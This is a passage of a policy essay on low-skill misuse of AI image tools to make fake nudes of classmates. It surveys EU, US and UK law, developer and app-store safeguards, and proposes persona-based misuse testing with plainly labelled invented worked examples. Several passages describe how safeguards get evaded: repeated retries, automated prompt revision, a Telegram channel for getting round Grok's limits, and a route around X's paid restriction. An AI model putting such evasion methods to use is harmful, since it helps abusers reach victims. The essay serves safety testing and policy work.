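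American states can go further than Congress, but few have done so. Ding and colleagues read 63 laws on intimate deepfakes from 44 states and found that most target people who make, request or spread the images. Only five explicitly mention technology companies. In Arkansas, the attorney general can sue the developer of an image generator used to make a deepfake if the developer had no reasonable safeguards. Tennessee made it an offence to knowingly produce, distribute or possess tools designed to create the banned material. An image editor that can undress people, but wasn't designed to, might be covered in Arkansas but not in Tennessee.

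In May 2026 Minnesota passed a sixth such law, which forbids anyone who controls a website or app from letting users "nudify" pictures with it. Read literally, the law could make the owner of a general image editor liable for a single failure, however good the editor's filters were. xAI sued to block it in July. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for the company but thinks the law is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. A safeguards test like the EU's would at least address the complaint that the law punishes companies that tried to prevent abuse.

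Britain's Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026. Platforms must remove intimate images within 48 hours of notification and prevent re-uploads, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). The Act makes nudification tools illegal, exposes technology executives to new liability, and prepares the way for applying the rules on illegal content to AI chatbots. It also creates an offence covering AI models optimised to create CSAM. Such models often reproduce the likeness of real children and were not previously illegal, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

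It is less clear how much of this is in force. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gave 29 June as the date for the whole Act, but DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a later note from another law firm, reports that only certain provisions took effect that day. The Act also covers protests, retail crime and much else (Wiggin, *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*), so a staggered start is unsurprising. The offence covering nudification tools may not be in force yet.

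| Law | What it bans or requires | Who has to comply | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban | No AI systems that make sexual fakes without consent, whether by design or for lack of safeguards | Providers that sell in the EU, and professional users | Partial nudity, fakes that aren't sexual, and probably private users |
| US Take It Down Act | No publishing of intimate images; removal within 48 hours | People who publish them, and platforms with users' content | Making the images, and supplying the tools |
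| UK Crime and Policing Act | No nudification tools or models optimised for CSAM; removal within 48 hours and no re-uploading | Makers of the tools and models, platforms and, later, chatbots | Parts of the Act had not started by July 2026 |

The EU still has no fixed deadline for removing deepfake pornography. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) criticise this, along with rules that rely on victims to find and report the images. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. Fifty members were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, including 46 women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament.

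Only eight of the members counted in that headline figure had manipulated images live on a site. Twenty-two members had a page that put a link to a nudification tool next to their name and portrait or biography. This is closer to peer misuse, because a site could do the same with a name and photograph that a pupil supplied. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover these "gateway" pages too.

### Product safety outside the frontier frameworks

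Developers' product-safety work is harder to assess than the law, because companies publish their rules more readily than their results. *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes OpenAI's system. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests. Automated tools, including classifiers, blocklists and hash-matching, then scan what users do, and trained staff review the accounts they flag. If the staff confirm a serious violation, the company closes all of the user's accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. It informs the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

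These measures address shootings, threats and other violence, and the statement doesn't mention sexual images. The usage policies it cites prohibit harassment and intimidation, which would cover a fake nude of a classmate, and the same detection systems could presumably look for one. But the later steps, human review and account closure, are less useful against this kind of abuse. Planning an attack takes time, so a reviewer may be able to intervene. A boy who wants a fake nude has it as soon as the product generates it, and closing his account the next day won't take it away from him, so prevention depends almost entirely on the product refusing the initial request.

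OpenAI published a community safety report and new protections for teenagers on 30 October. Its newsroom labels the cover image "An update on violence prevention", so violence seems to have remained the main subject.

Age-based protections mostly protect the teenager using the product. OpenAI's parental controls let parents link their account to their child's and change its settings, but not read the conversations. The company may alert parents if its systems and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. In peer misuse, the teenage user is the offender and may show no distress. A setting that stopped under-18s from altering photographs of real people would do more to protect classmates, but it would also block many harmless edits.

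Developers can also remove sexual images from training data. Ding and colleagues cite studies that found pornography, non-consensual images and known CSAM in large public datasets. Filtering is only a partial solution, because researchers have found that models can still generate CSAM afterward. A model may be able to combine what it has learned separately about how children look and how naked adults look.

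Some companies have begun adding "spicy" or "erotica" modes to their chatbots. A company that wants its product to make lawful sexual content has to tell real people from invented ones, which is much harder than building a model that can't depict nudity.

American law also requires online services to report apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children once they know about it, though they don't have to search for it. They have no such duty for images of adults. A fake nude of a 17-year-old could therefore lead to a police inquiry, while the same picture of a 19-year-old might lead only to a closed account. Reports help the police find offenders more than they help stop the picture from spreading.

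### App stores, search engines and payment firms

If a chatbot refuses a pupil's request, he may look for an app that will do it, and other companies largely determine whether he finds one. Ding and colleagues bring together several audits of these companies. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported in 2026 that Google's app store had 55 apps that could undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis or similar clothing, and Apple's had 47. People had downloaded the apps more than 705 million times. Far fewer people must have used them for abuse, since many of the apps presumably do other things too. Both companies removed dozens of apps after press coverage, which suggests that their own checks had missed the apps or let them through.

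Search engines performed no better. Independent researcher Genevieve Oh ran thousands of Google searches on 100 public figures. When she added "deepfake" to a name, the first page included a site with deepfake pornography 99.69% of the time. She was more or less searching for such results. Another audit searched Google, Yahoo and Bing for common terms for undressing tools, and every search returned a link to a working tool in the first 20 results. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general urged the three companies to steer users away from such results and complained that the searches didn't bring up a warning.

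The attorneys general also wrote to the big card and payment companies, asking them to stop serving sellers of these tools. Complying would cost these companies very little, because the whole nudification business is worth just over $36 million, according to The Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. But cutting off payments might not achieve much, because many sites already accept cryptocurrency.

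The same publication examined the technical suppliers of 85 nudification sites. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let visitors sign in with a Google account, which saves a pupil from creating an account with a company he has no reason to trust. Journalists have also documented thousands of advertisements for these apps on Instagram, which introduce the idea to people who weren't looking for it.

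The removals show that these businesses can act quickly, though they have tended to do so after a journalist or watchdog has done the checking for them.

### What happened after earlier closures

Efforts to shut down image abuse tend to displace users to other sites. In February 2018 Reddit banned its main deepfake group, which had more than 90,000 subscribers. Many of them moved to a dedicated website where they could watch and sell videos and get technical help. That site had over 650,000 users by the time it closed. The ban may not have caused this growth, since the technology also improved enormously in those years, but it did not end the activity.

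The website shut down in May 2025. Its operators said that a critical service provider had permanently terminated its service and that they had lost too much data to continue. The provider's name is unknown, but its withdrawal apparently closed a site that had stayed open through seven years of public criticism. No study seems to have measured whether users then made fewer fakes or made them elsewhere.

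A change of rules at a model-sharing repository gives a rough idea of how displacement works. In the spring of 2025 the repository banned models that depict real people. According to a news report that Ding and colleagues cite, users then downloaded more than 5,000 such models and uploaded them to another platform. Hawkins and colleagues had counted about 34,000 celebrity models on one repository before the rules changed. If the two counts cover roughly the same material, users rescued about 15% of it:

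5,000 ÷ 34,000 ≈ 15%.

The true share could be higher, because people may have saved other models privately or put them on sites that nobody checked. The rescued models were also probably the popular ones. Even so, moving the files took some effort, and nobody seems to have done it for most of the models.

Pages from a seized domain can also remain in search results. Shultz and colleagues found that search engines still listed records for 26 members of the European Parliament from domains that no longer worked, for instance because the authorities had seized them. They recommend that search engines automatically remove every result from a seized domain. Otherwise, a search for the victim's name may still connect her with pornography after the pictures are gone.

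Requests to Grok on X fell steeply after xAI restricted it, but nobody knows how many users moved to other tools. A Telegram channel devoted to getting around Grok's limits, with thousands of members, had appeared by early January.

Some schools in Australia and South Korea have instead tried to reduce the supply of photographs by letting pupils take their pictures out of the yearbook. This might stop a stranger, but the Lancaster boys also took pictures from social media and video calls. It also means that potential victims have to give up their pictures in their own school's yearbook to protect themselves.

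Nearly all of this evidence concerns committed users who had joined a forum, trained a model or followed a channel about evading filters, and who would be expected to move elsewhere. The evidence on pupils who act on impulse is poor, but small obstacles such as a refusal, a payment page or an extra search probably deter them much more.

### Would a stricter frontier developer change much?

Frontier developers can make a good case that efforts against peer misuse should focus on other actors. Some apps are built to do what a mainstream assistant does only when its safeguards fail, and skilled makers use open-weight models, which no company can supervise. On this view, nudification sites would remain even if every frontier developer adopted a strict threshold, and the money would do more good if regulators spent it on closing those sites.

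The Grok episode, though exceptional, shows that a mainstream assistant can itself become one of the largest sources of this material very quickly.

A developer's refusals and an app store's removals both add friction, and each makes the other more effective. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot refuses 1,000 pupils who ask for a fake nude on impulse. If apps that make such images are easy to find, 600 of the pupils go on to find one, compared with 200 if removals have made the apps hard to find.

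| Fake nudes made | Apps are easy to find | Apps are hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| **The chatbot complies** | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **The chatbot refuses** | 600 | 200 |

Hiding the apps prevents no cases among these pupils while the chatbot complies. The chatbot's refusal prevents 400 cases on its own and 800 if the apps are hidden too. A frontier developer's safeguards are therefore useful even while the apps exist, and would become more valuable if regulators succeeded against the apps. The numbers are made up, but the pattern holds whenever some people give up after a refusal because the alternative is too much trouble.

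Critics also reply that developers who release open-weight models supply the models behind the apps. This is plausible, but it doesn't clearly implicate frontier companies. Ding and colleagues name two families of open-weight image models as the basis of tens of thousands of altered versions. Neither family comes from the twelve companies whose frameworks METR compared, so a new category in those frameworks would not bind their developers. The EU ban might bind them if users could get sexual fakes from the released model without altering it much. If an operator has retrained the model, responsibility would fall mainly on the operator.

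The developers are right that stricter frontier models alone would leave most of the apps in business, but they would be less justified in concluding that their own safeguards don't matter. Shultz and colleagues want legal duties for app stores, payment firms, hosts and domain registrars, which would deal with the part of the problem that developers can't.

### The gap that remains

Some groups have neglected low-skill peer misuse much more than others. Legislators now pay it considerable attention when it involves sexual images, although US federal law applies only once the images are published. App stores, search engines and payment firms act, but often late and under pressure. Developers' product teams have rules and filters that should catch many cases, but outsiders can rarely tell how many. The frontier frameworks, with the small exception of Cohere's, do not cover it.

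Nobody provides a public, pre-release measure of how easily an unskilled person can get a harmful result from a new product, with a stated threshold for delaying the launch. Developers are well placed to close this gap because only they have the product before release. Premise 4 therefore holds, but the gap is smaller than the school cases might suggest.

The EU ban may narrow the gap further. A provider whose image editor could foreseeably be used to undress people must now show that its safeguards work, which is hard to do without testing them. If the final guidelines specify what evidence is needed, a company selling in Europe would already have much of what critics want for sexual fakes, whether or not its frontier framework mentions them. But the ban doesn't require the company to publish its test results, and a regulator may see them only after something has gone wrong.

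Less has been done about peer misuse that doesn't involve nudity. A cloned voice that makes a teacher sound racist, or a picture that puts a classmate in a bikini, falls outside the EU ban and usually outside laws on intimate images. The developer's own rules may be the only safeguard that stops an ordinary user from making these fakes.

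## How to measure the ease of misuse

The argument's fifth premise is that testers can usefully measure how easily an ordinary person gets a harmful result from a product. AI companies already run many safety tests, but most measure how often a model refuses, whether an expert can defeat its safeguards, or what it can do at its best. A product could do well on the first two kinds of test and still be easy for a pupil to misuse in an evening with a classmate's photograph.

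### Refusal rates and repeated tries

A refusal benchmark is a fixed set of harmful requests. Testers usually send each request to a model once, and people or software judge whether the reply is acceptable. The test takes little effort to repeat and makes models easy to compare.

But the resulting percentage describes single requests, and someone who gets a refusal can ask again. If a product refuses 99% of requests and each try is independent of the others, the chance of getting through at least once in 20 tries is:

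1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%.

| Refusal rate per try | Success in 1 try | In 5 tries | In 20 tries | In 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

Repeated tries aren't independent. If a filter fails on 1% of photographs and always works on the rest, a pupil with one photograph gains nothing by trying again. But people also learn from refusals. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool by the company PRISM Eval that revises its requests step by step. In a preliminary analysis, the requests' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Five independent tries at 8% would give only a 34% chance of any success. A pupil presumably learns more slowly than software built for the purpose, and we can only find out how much more slowly by watching people try.

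A model may comply with a harmful request and still give a useless answer. Lukošiūtė and Swanda put 100 realistic hacking questions to leading models, which complied with most of them but answered with only moderate accuracy. They also complain that many benchmark requests are quite unlike what real attackers type. An image editor might likewise accept a request for a fake nude and return a picture that nobody would recognise as the victim. A refusal benchmark that counts every accepted request as a failure would overstate the danger that editor poses.

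### Expert attacks and maximum capability

In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make a system misbehave. Goldstein and Sastry place red-teaming at the first stage of their framework because a single success shows that misuse is possible, but not how reliable, cheap or easy it is.

If a specialist gets a fake nude out of an image editor after two days' work, the company learns that its safeguards are imperfect, but not whether a 14-year-old would succeed in two minutes or give up. It learns more if the specialist fails, because most beginners would then fail too, provided the specialist tried the obvious requests as well as the clever ones.

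*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, so they don't show what a user could do with it. The published reports also rarely compare the result with what the same person could have done using ordinary tools.

Capability tests measure the most a model can do, sometimes with its safeguards off and with expert help. This makes sense for biological weapons, where nobody is sure what the next model will be able to do, but it makes less sense for fake nudes. Two products built on the same model would get the same capability score even if one had careful filters and the other had none.

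### Benchmarks with an unskilled user in mind

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, April 2024) came closer to describing the ordinary offender. MLCommons is a consortium of companies and academics that builds tests for AI. The paper defined three personas, or semi-fictional users, one of whom is an adult who wants to do harm but knows little about how. This person asks basic questions, barely understands AI models, and doesn't use special techniques to get round their safeguards.

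Apart from the age, that is a fair description of a low-skill offender. The benchmark's sex-related crimes category even includes abuse with intimate images. However, Vidgen and colleagues built the benchmark as a trial run and warned against using it to judge real systems. They generated its 43,090 prompts from templates.

The full version, AILuminate, has two personas. "Naive" users ask for harmful things directly, while "knowledgeable" ones have a basic understanding of AI safety and may offer a misleading excuse. The benchmark has 24,000 English prompts, divided evenly among 12 kinds of hazard. Half are for practice and half for official grading. The official half has about 500 naive prompts per hazard, enough to draw some conclusions about unskilled users. But the grades combine both personas, so a buyer can't see how a system treats the naive one.

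Most of the grades are also relative. A system earns "good" if its share of unsafe replies is between half and one and a half times that of a reference system, which Ghosh and colleagues derive from the best small, openly available models. Only the top grade, "excellent", has a fixed limit, which is 0.1% unsafe replies. No system they had tested met it. At that limit, a user who made 20 independent tries would still have about a 2% chance of getting an unsafe reply.

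A persona in these benchmarks is a style of writing prompts, and no real person takes part. Each test ends after one reply, when a real user would decide whether to try again. The main benchmark also covers only text, so it can show whether a chatbot encourages someone to share intimate pictures, but not whether an image editor will make them. Ghosh and colleagues also assembled a pilot set of 774 prompts for image generators, 486 of them about sexually explicit content. Those prompts describe a picture in words, whereas someone making a fake nude of a classmate starts from her photograph.

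MLCommons has since moved towards testing against more skilled attackers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) found that known methods of evading safeguards raised the share of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65% across eight open-weight models. This benchmark, too, is limited to text and to one reply per request.

### Tests that put a person at the keyboard

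Designers have long run usability tests, in which they watch ordinary people try to complete a task with a product and record how long it takes and where they give up. In 2019 Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist of the FTC, called on technology companies to also do "abusability testing", which means looking before launch for ways people could use a product to harm others. Abusability tests can use the same measurements as usability tests, but with the opposite goal. If the task is to make a fake nude, a product does well when most people fail or give up.

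Gibson and colleagues studied nudification sites in a similar way. Their method shows what a site offers and how many steps it requires, but not how often a general-purpose product's safeguards would fail.

Watchdog groups have tested chatbots by posing as teenagers. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds in conversations with ChatGPT. It also sent a set of prompts repeatedly to the underlying model and judged more than half of 1,200 replies to be harmful. These tests mainly covered dangers to the teenagers themselves, from self-harm, eating disorders or drugs. Testers could also pose as a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate. But the testers are adults who know what they are looking for, and a campaign group has a reason to choose prompts that are likely to produce failures. Such tests are therefore better at showing that a failure can happen than at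 estimating how often it does.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue for experiments with a larger number of participants. They complain that researchers often ask people to rate a model's output but rarely measure how much harm people can cause with the model as a "co-conspirator". Their proposed experiment has at least three conditions:

1. People attempt the task without AI, using search engines and other ordinary tools.
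2. The AI system attempts it alone.
3. People attempt it with the AI system, through the same interface that the public would use.

Comparing people with and without AI measures uplift. For an image editor, comparing the AI alone with people using it may be more revealing. Testing the editor alone is in effect a refusal benchmark, in which a script sends fixed requests. If 1% of scripted requests succeed and 30% of people do, the difference is due to persistence, rewording and whatever the interface leads people to try.

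Vaccaro and colleagues also want safety studies to be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. Missing a real danger is a worse mistake here than raising a false alarm, unlike in most behavioural research. They therefore reject "no significant difference" as proof of safety and ask researchers to show that any effect lies below a limit chosen in advance. Their paper is a proposal, and they report no trial of their own.

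### A protocol for an ordinary offender

These methods can be combined into a persona test, in which each tester acts as a defined kind of user. The people running it would have to decide four things before starting.

1. *The harmful result.* For a fake nude, this could be a realistic sexual picture in which someone who knows the target would recognise her. Two judges who don't know which product made the picture decide whether it qualifies.
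2. *The persona.* The testers are young adults with no technical training. The instructions give them a motive, an ordinary photograph and a new account, but no advice about the product.
3. *The time and money allowed.* An hour and $10 would be reasonable for a pupil acting on impulse.
4. *The stopping point.* A test ends when the tester succeeds, runs out of time or gives up.

Giving up is the hardest behavior to reproduce realistically. People paid to attempt a task tend to keep going, as the laboratory volunteers in the biology trial did, so testers should receive the same fee whether they stop after one minute or sixty, and be free to leave when they stop. They would still be acting, with no real grudge and no fear of getting caught. A second group should play the jealous former partner and be told to keep trying over several evenings.

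Each test should report the share of testers who succeed, the median time, the cost, the number of steps, how many stop after the first refusal, and how easily they find the product or feature. A single combined score, though simpler, would hide the reason for a bad result. If an editor complies only on the tenth request, the company can fix it by limiting retries, but an editor that complies on the first request needs a better filter.

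The protocol also needs harmless tasks because, as Maple and colleagues point out, a system that does nothing is safe only in an empty sense. An image editor that rejects every photograph of a person would get a perfect score for preventing fake nudes but be useless for editing holiday pictures. The harmless tasks should be ordinary edits, including some that a crude filter might reject, such as brightening a picture taken at a swimming pool.

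### A worked example with two products

Suppose a chatbot and a photo-sharing app use the same image model and the same filter. The chatbot suspends image editing for a day after three refusals. The app lets people retry immediately and puts an "edit" button under every picture their friends post. One hundred testers try each product. They first get five minutes to find the editing feature without help, and those who fail are shown where it is. All the figures are invented.

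| | Chatbot | Photo app |
|---|---|---|
| Found the feature without help | 35 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Got a refusal on the first request | 98 | 98 |
| Stopped after the first refusal | 60 | 20 |
| Succeeded within 5 minutes | 3 | 5 |
| Succeeded within 15 minutes | 4 | 14 |
| Succeeded within an hour | 4 | 31 |
| Median time, successful testers | 4 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Median number of requests, successful testers | 2 | 9 |
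| Median cost, successful testers | Nothing | $2 |

A refusal benchmark would score the products equally, because each refused 98 of the 100 first requests. Over an hour, though, the app complied for almost eight times as many testers as the chatbot did. With 100 testers per product, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 1% to 10% for the chatbot and from 22% to 41% for the app, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

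The number of people who have succeeded by a given time is a better measure of ease of misuse than the median time to success, because it also takes account of those who never succeed. The median among successful testers was 4 minutes with the chatbot and 17 with the app, even though the chatbot was harder to misuse. The chatbot's few successes came early because it suspended everyone who kept trying.

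The app's lead grows further once the test takes into account how easy the feature is to find. If people who can't find it give up, and finding it has no bearing on later success, the share of would-be offenders who get a picture is:

chatbot: 35% × 4% = 1.4%

photo app: 90% × 31% ≈ 28%.

The app would then produce about 20 times as many offenders from the same number of people with the same idea. Its developer could probably reduce that number a good deal by copying the chatbot's limit on retries, without changing the model.

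A company could also base a release rule on the result, for example that no more than 5% of testers may succeed within an hour. The chatbot's true success rate could be as high as 10%, so its measured 4% doesn't show that it meets this rule. The rule should apply to the top of the confidence interval. Showing that a product with a 4% success rate meets it would then take about 1,500 testers, so improving the product until hardly anyone succeeds would be cheaper.

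### What zero successes can prove

Suppose the chatbot's developer improves the filter, runs the test again, and none of the 100 testers succeeds. The true success rate could still be about 3%. If it were exactly 3%, the chance that 100 testers in a row would fail is:

0.97^100 ≈ 5%.

If *n* tries produce no successes, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is roughly 3 divided by *n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

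The three per cent rate applies only to users who try to make a fake, and nobody knows how many would. If a product has a billion users and one in a thousand tries, that is a million people, of whom up to 30,000 could succeed. If one in 100,000 tries, up to 300 could.

To show that no more than 100 in a million would-be offenders (1 in 10,000) would succeed, the developer would need 30,000 testers to try and all fail. Paying them $20 each would cost $600,000, which a large company could afford once, but not for every update.

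Refusal benchmarks remain useful because software can make 30,000 tries far more cheaply than people can. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past experiments to estimate how well benchmark scores predict results with people, then saving new human trials for spot checks and worrying cases. For the invented app, this comparison would have shown early that its refusal rate poorly predicted what people could get.

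Premise 5 is therefore sound if the aim is to find serious failures like Grok's before launch, or to check whether an update has made misuse easier, but it is wrong if it means a small test can certify a popular product as safe.

### Legal limits on testing

A tester who generates CSAM to check a filter may be committing the same crime as an offender. The UK government's factsheet on the Crime and Policing Act confirms that it is illegal in Britain to create, possess or distribute such images, including AI-generated ones. The ban also has an ethical basis. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt, in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, argue that creating this material does harm even if nobody shares it.

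The Act contains a partial solution, the "technology testing defence", which lets ministers make regulations that protect authorised testers from prosecution. The government's original proposal covered only the investigation of CSAM generators, according to a UK Parliament memorandum. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) describes a wider version that also covers extreme pornography and NCII. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that the government meant the defence for technology firms and child-safety charities, and that some campaigners wanted more.

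Ministers promised close supervision of testers, who would have to meet strict conditions, according to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). Parliament would have to approve the regulations, and breaking the conditions could become a crime. Until the regulations exist, the defence protects nobody. In August 2026, the published text of the Act still listed its new offence of making or possessing a CSAM generator as not in force. That offence has a separate defence for anyone who can prove they acted to prevent or investigate crime. A company's tester could try to rely on it, but only as a defendant, and it covers the generator, not the images.

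American law is less clear. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, explains that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated CSAM but not fake pornographic images of real teenage girls. Testers can't safely switch to invented children either, because a federal statute bans obscene computer-generated images of minors even if no real child exists, according to the law firm Traverse Legal's summary, *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) warns that developers, researchers and company representatives can also face legal risk for providing a model that others use to make CSAM.

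Stanford researchers want Congress to create a safe harbor that would let companies test their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. After the Grok scandal, Pfefferkorn called for immediate hearings on the idea. Pixel Envy's blog post *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* supports the change but expresses doubt that xAI is much interested in making its model safer. A safe harbor would remove an excuse for not testing, but the law would still need to require testing by companies that don't want to do it.

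Independent testers also risk breaking a product's terms of service, which usually prohibit requests for fake nudes. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) argues that such terms deter outside researchers, who fear legal reprisals, and proposes that companies promise not to punish good-faith research. That promise would not protect testers from criminal prosecution.

### Consent, welfare and stand-in tasks

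Most of the persona test can avoid CSAM by using photographs of adults. Volunteers would have to agree in writing to the exact kind of image the test might produce, who would see it and when the company would delete it. They should also be strangers to the testers and be able to withdraw. Agreeing to "image testing" in general would not be enough, since a volunteer might accept a fake bikini picture but refuse a fake nude.

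Testers need protection as well, because repeatedly trying to degrade a real person can be distressing even when that person has consented. A company can limit the number of sessions, offer counselling and let testers leave without losing their fee. It can also show testers only a notice that the product has complied, and have a small, trained team judge the finished picture.

If a real fake nude is unacceptable even with consent, the test needs a stand-in, or proxy task. Each of these has a cost:

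| Stand-in | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The product decides whether to accept the request but doesn't generate the picture | Whether the first safeguards work | Filters that check the finished picture, and whether it would look real |
| A temporary rule forbids a harmless edit, such as adding a hat, and testers try to get it | How people respond to refusals, and how many give up | How good the nudity filter is |
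| Testers make an allowed edit to a volunteer's photograph | How easy the feature is to find and use | Every safeguard |

Two or three stand-ins together would cover more than any one alone. Vaccaro and colleagues want evidence that performance on a stand-in predicts performance on other, similar tasks before anyone relies on it. For fake nudes, a company could check the stand-ins once against a small test with consenting adults, then use only the stand-ins.

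None of this shows how a product treats a photograph of a 14-year-old. Many products presumably have stricter rules for children, but those rules help only if the software recognises that the person is a child. A developer can test that step lawfully, without requesting any sexual image, by giving the software ordinary photographs, with parents' permission, and measuring how often it estimates that a 15-year-old is an adult. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, guidance from an industry group, similarly calls for lawful tests that reflect how offenders behave.

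### Published scores and companies that study for the test

Abusers as well as buyers can use published scores. Maple and colleagues reasoned that nobody can take back a published result, so they published an overall grade for each system but withheld the attacks, and they reported results for particular hazards only as averages across all eight systems.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Child-safety experts told Maple and colleagues that results on child sexual exploitation for each system would help organisations that respond to such abuse. The team expects to publish those results once it can attach margins of error.

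For peer misuse, a developer could publish its release threshold and whether the product met it, and send the detailed results to a regulator. If an outside group finds a serious failure, it can tell the company first and publish after a fixed period, as security researchers often do with software flaws. Without that deadline, a company could keep a bad result secret by never repairing the product.

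A company may also tune its product to score well on a benchmark without making the product safer. Vidgen and colleagues made developers promise not to train on their benchmark or teach their systems to refuse only the topics it covers, and threatened to ban those who broke the rules. AILuminate goes further by keeping its official prompts secret and holding others in reserve.

Human testers are harder to prepare for, since they don't all write the same thing. But a company that knew which accounts belonged to testers could apply stricter filters to them. So an outside tester should open accounts as an ordinary customer would, from ordinary devices, and not announce the date of the test. This conflicts with asking the company for permission, but a regulator could authorise the tests without telling the company when they will happen.

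Someone also has to choose the testers and the threshold. Goldstein and Sastry note that employees may play down risks if they think their company wants to launch, while outside testers who sign non-disclosure agreements may be unable to speak up if the company misrepresents their findings. A third party that runs the test and controls publication would avoid both problems, as long as its income didn't depend on the company.

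### Testing a model or a finished product

Vidgen and colleagues tested language models without extra safety filters and ignored the interface. This is sensible for comparing models and helps a business that wants to build on one, but it is a poor way to measure the ease of misuse because ordinary people use models only through products.

In the worked example, the two products used the same model and filter, so the difference in success came entirely from the rest of each product. Other features can matter as much, such as whether a new user must give an age, whether editing is free, and whether the result appears in front of the victim's friends. Testing the whole product also catches mistakes in how its parts fit together. For example, after X restricted image editing to paying users, other users could still edit images through Grok's website and app.

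However, the results of a product test go out of date sooner, because a company can change a filter or a button overnight. Vidgen and colleagues' rules dealt with this by requiring developers to present any altered system as untested. A developer could repeat a small persona test whenever it changes the image model, the safeguards or the places where the editing feature appears, and rely on automated tests for minor updates.

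Model tests are still the right choice for open-weight models, because the developer can't know what products other people will build. The developer can at least test whether someone who installs the model by following the official instructions gets a fake nude on a plain request. This is close to the EU ban's criterion of "significant technical modification". If beginners succeed in a test before release, the developer still has time to change the training data or the default safeguards.
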